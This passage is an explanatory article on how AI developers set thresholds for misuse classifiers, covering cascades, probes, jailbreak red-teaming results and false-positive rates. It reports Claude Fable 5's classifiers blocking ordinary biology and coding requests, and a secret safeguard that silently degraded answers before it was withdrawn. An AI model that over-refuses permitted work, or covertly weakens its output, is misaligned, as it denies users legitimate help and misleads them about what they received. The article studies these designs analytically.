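2. Another model removes any refusals from the results.
3. The researchers translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, so that each kind of content appears in many forms.
4. They train language models on these examples and on a large pool of harmless text from contractors.

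The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier gave a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped the answer as soon as a score exceeded the threshold.

Because a model writes the examples, developers can cover harms that rarely appear in real traffic, which were the main difficulty for OpenAI's moderation team. But a classifier learns to catch only the harms its developers list. The chemical-weapons classifier, for example, doesn't learn to catch someone planning a bank robbery, because its allowed list includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry.

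The allowed list also improves recall. Adding its examples to training data that already included the general pool of harmless text improved robustness against attacks by more than 40%. Without these examples, a classifier probably gives ordinary chemistry high scores, so the threshold has to be set higher to avoid blocking it.

### Two thresholds under three limits

The prompt classifier and the answer classifier each needed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs and chose the one that caught the most attacks in a test set while the whole system stayed within three limits:

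- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns
- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat prompts
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful

This is the Neyman-Pearson problem with three constraints instead of one.

Developers put robustness first in an early prototype. Red-teamers, who try to break a system's safeguards, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

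The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 more refused conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. In automated tests, the model blocked over 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them.

### From a million exchanges to 500 refusals

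*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the system that followed in January 2026, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system scores a prompt together with the answer so far.

An activation probe, a linear layer that scores Claude's internal activations, screens every exchange. Claude computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It produces a logit after each token and averages recent logits so that a single odd word doesn't flag the exchange.

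If the probe's score exceeds its threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which the researchers trained from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe's logit is 2, a score of 0.88. If the larger classifier's logit is −3, the final logit is −0.25 and the final score is 0.44. If the larger classifier's logit is 3 instead, the final score is 0.92. The system refuses when the final score crosses a second threshold.

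For a month from 1 December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges would have gone through.

The 0.05% refusal rate counts both correct and mistaken refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than that. Precision could still be very low. If 20 exchanges in a million were dangerous and the system caught all of them, 480 of its 500 refusals would be mistakes.

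### Why the probe can have a low threshold

If the probe refused exchanges by itself at its current threshold, it would refuse 55,000 per million instead of 500. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because the system escalates flagged exchanges instead of refusing them. A false positive from the probe uses some computation, and the user usually notices nothing.

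Under Elkan's rule, the threshold for escalating to a second check can be much lower than the threshold for refusing. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is again about 0.02. If a needless second check is also a hundredth as bad as a needless refusal, a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a needless check, and the threshold for escalating should be about 0.0002.

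Anthropic set its thresholds without assigning costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains the procedure for an earlier cascade, which had a small language model in place of the probe, but does not restate it for the final system. The researchers set the larger classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, and the small model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attack examples from Anthropic's red-teaming.

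The two thresholds therefore limit different errors. Public chats, nearly all of them harmless, determine the threshold for refusing, and known attacks determine the threshold for sending an exchange to the larger classifier. Both samples may differ from live traffic. In production, the earlier cascade refused 0.036% of exchanges, about a third of the 0.1% on WildChat, partly because an exchange had to exceed two thresholds to be refused and perhaps also because Claude's users ask for different things. A new kind of attack may also score lower than the known examples.

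### What a cascade can and can't improve

As in OpenAI's cascade, the system misses any harmful exchange that the first stage doesn't escalate. Suppose the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the system refuses 90% of those. Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Lowering the final threshold can raise recall to 95% at most, and reaching that figure could mean refusing everything the probe escalates.

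In a simple cascade, where the larger classifier alone makes the final decision, the system refuses only what both classifiers flag. It therefore can't catch anything that the larger classifier would miss if it read all the traffic. But the cascade costs less to run, so an operator can afford a better classifier.

Anthropic's measurements fit this account. One large classifier run on every exchange refused 0.038% of production traffic, and the earlier cascade refused 0.036%. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in the two systems at nearly the same rate. The cascade needed less than a fifth of the computation, although part of that reduction came from newer, more efficient classifiers.

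The cascade also explains little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. When the researchers rebuilt the 2025 design, which used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The January system refused slightly more than the earlier cascade.

Combining the two logits is a different kind of improvement because it can move the ROC curve. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a language-model classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. When two classifiers make different mistakes, each can correct some of the other's. The combination let through fewer attacks than either the probe or the classifier alone when every system was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

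In total, the January system used 3.5% as much computation as the rebuilt 2025 design. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and no universal jailbreak.

This was the lowest rate of any system the researchers tested, but one discovery is too few to rank systems by. Red-teamers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt 2025 design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

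Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Recall on that traffic was zero at any threshold, and a refusal rate measured on ordinary users would not have revealed the problem.

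### Google's band between two thresholds

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They built a cascade for Gemini that uses a language model only when the probe's score, p, lies between two thresholds, τ1 and τ2. The cascade can therefore flag a prompt based on the probe's score alone.

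| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| p ≤ τ1 | Allow |
| τ1 < p < τ2 | Use the language model's verdict |
| p ≥ τ2 | Flag |

The width of the band sets the cost:

average cost per prompt = cost of the probe + (share of prompts in the band × cost of the language model)

If τ1 and τ2 are equal, the band is empty and the probe alone classifies every prompt. If the band covers the whole scale, every prompt goes to the language model. Moving τ1 usually changes the number of prompts sent to the language model more than moving τ2 does, because most prompts are harmless and score low. Suppose 92% of prompts score below τ1 and 0.5% score above τ2. Raising τ2 to the top of the scale would send at most another 0.5% of prompts to the language model, while lowering τ1 could send many times more.

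Anthropic's cascade is close to the case where τ2 is at the top of the scale. The larger classifier checks every exchange that the probe flags, including those with the highest scores. Checking the highest-scoring exchanges adds little computation because there are few of them, and it lets the larger classifier correct the probe's errors before the system refuses.

Kramár and colleagues got a lower error by sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was wide. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone. If prompts were equally long, this cascade would send Flash about 2% of them. Past the share of prompts that gave the lowest error, sending more to the language model increased the error, presumably because the probe judged prompts with very high or very low scores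 better than the language model did.

"Error" here is a weighted average of three error rates: missed attacks (weight 5), false positives on ordinary prompts (weight 50), and false positives on harmless cybersecurity prompts (weight 2). Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts for much less than a single missed attack, despite having ten times the weight. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

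A probe can also fail on a whole class of traffic that its training didn't cover. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. A simple probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in the long prompts. The probe they selected, which averages over short stretches and keeps the highest result, missed 3%. A cascade with the simple probe as its first stage would have missed nearly all of these attacks unless τ1 was low enough for them to reach the second stage.

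### Users in sensitive fields

The refusal rate across all traffic can be much lower than the rate for chemists or security researchers, whose ordinary work looks like the harm the classifier is meant to find. If the system refused 500 of a million exchanges, and all 500 were among the 10,000 from people in such fields, it would refuse 5% of their exchanges but only 0.05% of exchanges overall.

Both companies measured false positives in the fields that their classifiers cover, and found much higher rates there than in general traffic.

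| Classifier | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Public chats about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test at PhD level | 26.05% |
| Google's selected probe | Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% |
| Google's selected probe | Single harmless prompts about cybersecurity | 6.7% |
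| Google's selected probe | Longer harmless conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% |

In Anthropic's rows, the figures for conversations and public chats include only refusals that the classifiers added to Claude's own. Exam questions aren't typical of what chemists ask a chatbot, so the 3.4% is probably a better guide to daily use than the 26%, though the 3.4% is still nine times the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests the smaller ones lacked the expertise to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

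The January 2026 figures include no separate rate for scientists, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. The probe's logit has a weight of 0.55 in the final decision, so some of that tendency may affect refusals as well as escalations. Anthropic later deliberately accepted more refusals of harmless requests when it set wider thresholds for Claude Fable 5.

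In Google's case, the way the researchers set the threshold contributed to the problem. They chose the threshold using ordinary prompts and attacks and left harmless cybersecurity prompts for the final test, so those prompts had no influence on it. Kramár and colleagues do say, however, that flagging some of them is acceptable.

Passing doubtful cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second stage could reduce false alarms for most people but increase them for security researchers. When Flash classified the same material by itself, it flagged fewer ordinary prompts (0.3%) than the probe did, but more of the single cybersecurity prompts (14.1%) and the longer conversations (19.7%).

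### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Anthropic also runs a check that doesn't block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude, given a short instruction after each response, assesses the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026.

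Self-assessment adds little computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) puts the increase at less than 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026). Self-assessment also covers many more kinds of harm than the Constitutional Classifiers do. Phoenix reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, recall on the removed category hardly fell.

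At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That rate would be far too high for refusals, since it is 20 times the January system's refusal rate. It is easier to accept here because a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user, but the flags still need sorting. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others.

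Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across flags. Each night, according to Phoenix, the system groups flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. This can remove most random false alarms. Suppose a harmless account has 20 conversations a day and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. The account then has an 18% chance of at least one flag a day, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. An account with five harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of being flagged, has a 93% chance of three or more.

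The calculation is too optimistic for people in sensitive fields, because their false alarms aren't independent. A laboratory that asks about pathogens every day could trigger flags every day, and grouping those flags would make the laboratory look more suspicious.

In one investigation, self-assessment uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, Phoenix reports, and Anthropic sent evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The method works less well for blocking in real time. In a test, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could tell when the system had blocked them and try again.

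The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it isn't recall on all harmful conversations. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment would flag 624 of the 800. If it flagged none of the other 200, its true recall would be 62%. If it flagged some of them, the comparison would count those correct flags as false positives.

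Harms that both systems miss are harder to detect. Claude learned to assess conversations from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Phoenix notes that Claude also misses the harms that model misses. If the classifier used for comparison misses them too, the 78% figure will not reflect them. People could look for such cases by reading a random sample of conversations that neither system flagged, but the sample would have to be very large if the cases are rare.

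## Claude Fable 5: blocking harmless requests on purpose

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organizations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this strength to everyone eventually, but a week before it did, *Expanding Project Glasswing* still described building safeguards that were both strong and precise enough as "a major challenge".

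On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. The cybersecurity classifiers use a cascade of a probe followed by a language model, as in Constitutional Classifiers. When the classifiers flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead.

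Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards "conservatively", meaning they would err towards flagging harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company put robustness and coverage first to release Fable 5 sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, because classifiers miss some harmful requests and people can disguise others. A request gets through only if it looks clearly safe. Fable 5's safety margin was much wider than that of any earlier Claude model.

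The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. Suppose that seriously harmful requests score 0.7 or more, and that a weak jailbreak lowers any score by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful request at 0.7 drops to 0.4 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.2, the classifier still flags it, and the jailbreak unblocks only requests that originally scored below 0.5, most of which were harmless.

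In July Anthropic published the four categories it uses to sort cybersecurity requests. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
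| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for a certificate | Allow |

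Much of the safety margin covers low-risk use, and it also covers some benign use, where Anthropic counts any block as a false positive.

In biology, Anthropic went much further and blocked almost all requests. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted that to be enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. For example, Mythos 5 beat specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

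Legitimate research can also look alarming. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the broad block on the grounds that the consequences of missing a harmful request "could potentially be catastrophic".

### A weaker answer in place of a refusal

Sending a flagged request to Opus 4.8 makes a false positive less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. This justifies a lower threshold, as in the first stage of a cascade. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal but 500 times as bad as a needless fallback, the threshold under Elkan's rule falls from about 0.02 to about 0.002.

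This works only if the weaker model is much less useful to an attacker. Flagging a harmful request prevents only the harm that an attacker could do with Fable 5 but not with Opus 4.8. If an attacker could do half as much damage with Opus 4.8, a miss would be only 250 times as bad as a needless fallback, and the threshold should be about 0.004.

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. But when the models had to reproduce known software flaws from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded in 83.8% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 on this second task therefore hardly limits either honest users or attackers.

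The fallback also wasn't available everywhere by default. In Anthropic's apps, the user saw a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. Through the main programming interface (API), the system refused unless the developer had set up a fallback. A false positive was therefore more disruptive there, especially in automated work, where one refusal can stop a long chain of tasks.

### How many harmless requests did it catch?

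Anthropic's early data showed that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June, the request was downgraded to Opus 4.8. The same question got a normal answer the next day. CSO, a security publication, reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, had routine work on incident response and basic forensics rerouted, although Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use.

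An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how often the classifier blocks harmless requests. Its author is unnamed, but the method is clear and repeatable. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and sent them to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
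|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the blocks came from Fable 5's extra classifiers, not from refusals common to all Claude models. The blocks appeared as errors, with no fallback answer.

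The samples are small. The classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions, but its true block rate for the subject could plausibly be as low as 78%. The test also does not establish that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. If the rates were equal, all four unblocked questions would still fall in the same subject about one time in ten. The chemistry result is easier to interpret because Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which targeted only chemical weapons, had flagged only 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions.

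Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides a better-sourced figure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful work.

These figures differ because they cover different material. The tester chose half of the subjects for their closeness to biology, chemistry or medicine, while most people use Fable 5 for other things. In high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine together, the safeguards blocked 32 of 45 questions, or 71%. If 5% of all sessions concerned such subjects and the safeguards interrupted 71% of those, they would interrupt 3.6% of all sessions. If the tester had replaced mathematics, philosophy and econometrics with three subjects that the safeguards blocked completely, the share of test questions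 blocked would have risen from 36% to 73%.

Anthropic's 5% figure isn't a false positive rate either, because it includes correct flags and counts sessions rather than requests. A session with one fallback among 50 requests counts the same as a session with 50 fallbacks. The figure fairly describes the average customer's experience, but a biology teacher would have learned more from the exam test.

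Much less is known about how many harmful requests the classifiers miss. In a test of exploit writing where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, the cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In a separate bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic has not published how many more harmful requests the wider margin catches than a narrower one would, so outsiders can't calculate the benefit of accepting the extra false positives.

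### The hidden safeguard

The launch announcement listed three areas, but the system card described a fourth safeguard, against requests to help develop advanced language models. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Unlike the others, this safeguard was invisible. According to the original text, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and which has since changed, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

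AI researchers objected strongly, more to the secrecy than to the restriction. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to them. But he wrote that he could not trust a model that might become less intelligent without notice, and he asked why Anthropic hadn't used an ordinary classifier with a fallback.

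Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Flagged requests about AI development now fall back visibly to an Opus model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's apology and explanation. Anthropic wrote that invisible safeguards can target requests more narrowly, "with very few false positives", while visible ones have to be more robust because users can probe them.

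A user who sees a fallback notice can reword the request and try again until the notice disappears. A visible classifier therefore has to catch the rewordings as well as the original, which requires a wider margin and produces more false positives. A hidden safeguard can use a narrower margin because it doesn't reveal whether an attempt succeeded.

But each hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. Researchers who see a fallback can switch to another model or complain. If the answer is silently weakened instead, they may build on it, and Anthropic won't hear about the mistake. A very low false positive rate does little to make up for this, since no user can tell whether they are among the exceptions.

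### June: one technique blocked, more coding flagged

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic examined the report and found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could produce the same results. It therefore described the finding as a minor jailbreak that reached the safety margin but not the dangerous capabilities behind it. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks whose first criterion is how much an attacker gains over existing tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, regardless of other factors.

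Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. The classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a news summary, reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on one software benchmark after its return. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with an increase in false positives.

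The 99% figure measures recall on a single technique, not on cyberattacks in general. It is also a per-attempt rate. If attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though the roughly 99 blocked attempts would give Anthropic a good chance of noticing.

### August: a better biology classifier

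The biology update of 7 August went in the other direction, reducing biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. If the mix of requests was the same before and after, at least about 85 of every 100 fallbacks under the old classifier were for requests that Anthropic now lets through. The old classifier's precision in biology would then be at most about 15% by the company's later standard.

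The exam results suggest that the old classifier scored school biology about as high as virology. Raising its threshold would have reduced fallbacks, but it would probably have let through research requests along with the school questions, so Anthropic had to change the scores to separate the two.

Anthropic did this by rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then built new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Afterwards, questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology mostly reached Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Raising the threshold on the old classifier's scores is unlikely to have produced that pattern.

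Part of the improvement came from new rules that changed what the classifier should catch. Anthropic published no miss rate for either version, saying only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and dual-use research. The classifier clearly became better at distinguishing lessons from research, but it may also have become slightly more likely to miss something dangerous.

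### Was the margin too wide?

Weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false positive can justify flagging a request that is 99.99% likely to be harmless, if a miss is bad enough. Critics can reply that a miss is catastrophic only when Fable 5's answer would help someone cause a catastrophe. Explaining what protein is doesn't help anyone build a weapon, even if the person asking intends to build one. Missing such a request does almost no harm, so no threshold based on this weighing would block it.

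The June update is open to a similar objection. Anthropic itself described the newly blocked behaviour as routine defensive work that many other models could do, yet the block caused more false alarms for programmers. The company can answer that blocking requests in this margin helps protect against dangerous ones, because attackers who keep each small gain can start their next attempt closer to the dangerous requests. Anthropic was also trying to get export controls lifted, so the security benefit was not the only thing at stake.

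Anthropic's best argument for the launch is that it had only a crude classifier, and building a more precise one first would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everybody, including the large majority whose sessions never triggered the safeguards. Biologists who got a fallback used Opus 4.8, the same model they would have had if Anthropic had waited. This argument is persuasive for users of the apps, but less so for those who got an error and no answer.

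This argument also holds only for a limited time. The August update showed that most of the biology fallbacks weren't necessary, but removing them took about two months of work. The margin was reasonable as a stopgap in June, but it would have been hard to defend if it had still been in place in December.

Waiting was worse for security professionals. People such as Lee defend systems against attackers who may already have capable tools, and a fallback gives the defender the weaker model. No adjustment to a shared threshold solves this, because much of their work looks exactly like an attack.

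### Different thresholds for different users

The difference between a penetration test and a break-in is who is doing it and with whose permission. The request often doesn't contain this information, so Anthropic gets it by checking the user. Vetted users get the same model with fewer blocks, which amounts to a higher threshold for them.

Base rates show why this makes sense. Suppose the wording of a request raises the odds of harmful intent 100-fold. If one in 10,000 unvetted users is an attacker, the probability of harm is about 1%. If vetting reduces that to one in a million, the same wording gives a probability of about 0.01%. A threshold of 0.2% would flag the unvetted user's request but not the vetted user's. False positives also disrupt vetted users more, since the blocked requests are their daily work, which justifies raising the threshold further.

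Anthropic runs two such schemes. The Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it expanded on 6 October to three tiers, which also cover Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, loosens the biology safeguards but leaves all the others in place, so a verified biologist who asks for an exploit meets the same cybersecurity threshold as anyone else.

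One reason to keep some limits for everyone is that vetting can fail, and a criminal might steal a verified account. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reports that Anthropic reviews applications directly and blocks prohibited uses even for accepted companies. Anthropic also offers the stronger model, Mythos, without loosening a general-purpose chatbot's limits. Its Claude Security product runs Mythos on a customer's own code to find flaws and suggest patches, which limits the task instead of relying only on trust in the user.

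Verified access moves the remaining false positives onto people who can't get verified, such as students, amateurs and small firms. It also gives AI companies considerable power over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI vets security researchers in a similar two-tier system. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September only to organizations in the United States, so a hospital security team in another country faced the public threshold even if it could prove its identity.

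### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Thresholds can also differ between models. Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic had kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. When a model is less useful to attackers, each harmful request that its classifier misses does less harm, so the classifier needs a narrower safety margin.

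In September, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards on its strongest public model too, with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but the two aren't equivalent, because part of the drop came from letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws. Anthropic had classed some of that work as high-risk in July, so blocking it then was correct under the rules and became a mistake only when the rules changed. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

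The announcement also describes the August figure more narrowly, as 85% fewer flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The original post applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. If the narrower version is right, total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85%.

In November, Anthropic again used one model with two sets of safeguards for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity and protein design, it gives a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. Professionals in those two fields still have to apply for verification to get the full model.

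## OpenAI's child abuse image classifier: unequal detection at one threshold

When Fable 5 flagged a harmless question, the user usually still got an answer from a weaker model. Errors are much more serious for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A missed image can leave a child with an abuser, and a false alarm can lead to a report to the authorities.

Platforms find known abuse images by computing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload and comparing it with the hashes of images that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. The usual kind of hash still matches after someone resizes or compresses the file, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*. But matching misses new images because their hashes are not on any list. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists sextortion and AI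 image generators among the sources of new material. ROOST develops free safety software, including Coop, a tool for reviewing and reporting flagged images.

A classifier can score images that nobody has seen before. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds. One is trained on confirmed abuse images. The other combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, so its developers don't have to handle abuse images. This second kind can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit.

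On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier of the first kind, free to organizations it has vetted. Applicants must be able to review flagged images and report abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

### A missed child or an innocent suspect

François and colleagues point out that new images are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused. Finding one can start the search for the victim.

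Wrongful reports also do serious harm, as they did to the people Meta wrongly banned for child exploitation. Wilde (2026), in *One Law, Two Problems*, describes about 2,300 referrals in 2024 that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia dropped because the people referred had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material. The detection systems may have been right about the images, so these cases are weak evidence of classifier errors. But they still took up prosecutors' time, because a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. The prosecutors' unit has thirteen prosecutors for this work, and in 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations.

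A fairly low threshold is reasonable here, as in the first stage of a cascade, because human reviewers check what the classifier flags. If a reviewer recognizes a false alarm, nobody is accused, but a stranger has still looked at someone's private photograph.

### Training on images that are illegal to possess

Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, so OpenAI couldn't collect examples from the web. Many countries also ban AI-generated abuse images, so it couldn't generate examples the way Anthropic did for chemical weapons. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI instead trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past NCMEC cases. Another company, Hive, limits what it stores from customers who use its classifier. Its *CSAM Detection* explains that it turns each file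 into an embedding, deletes the original and classifies the embedding.

ROOST notes that NCMEC's statistics reflect how much abuse is detected and reported, not how much occurs. Training data probably has the same limitation, because past cases include only abuse that someone found and reported. If earlier tools overlooked some groups of children more often, fewer images of those children reached the case files, and the new classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

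The law also limits what customers can measure. A platform can calculate the classifier's precision by having reviewers check its flags. To calculate recall, it would need a collection of abuse images that includes the ones the classifier misses. It generally can't keep such a collection, so it has to rely on the developer's figures.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its child abuse image classifier. A model card describes how a model works, how well it performs and where it fails. Most AI developers publish them, but ROOST calls this the first for a classifier of child abuse images. The card reports results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by the children's estimated age, race and sex. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

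### Half as many flags

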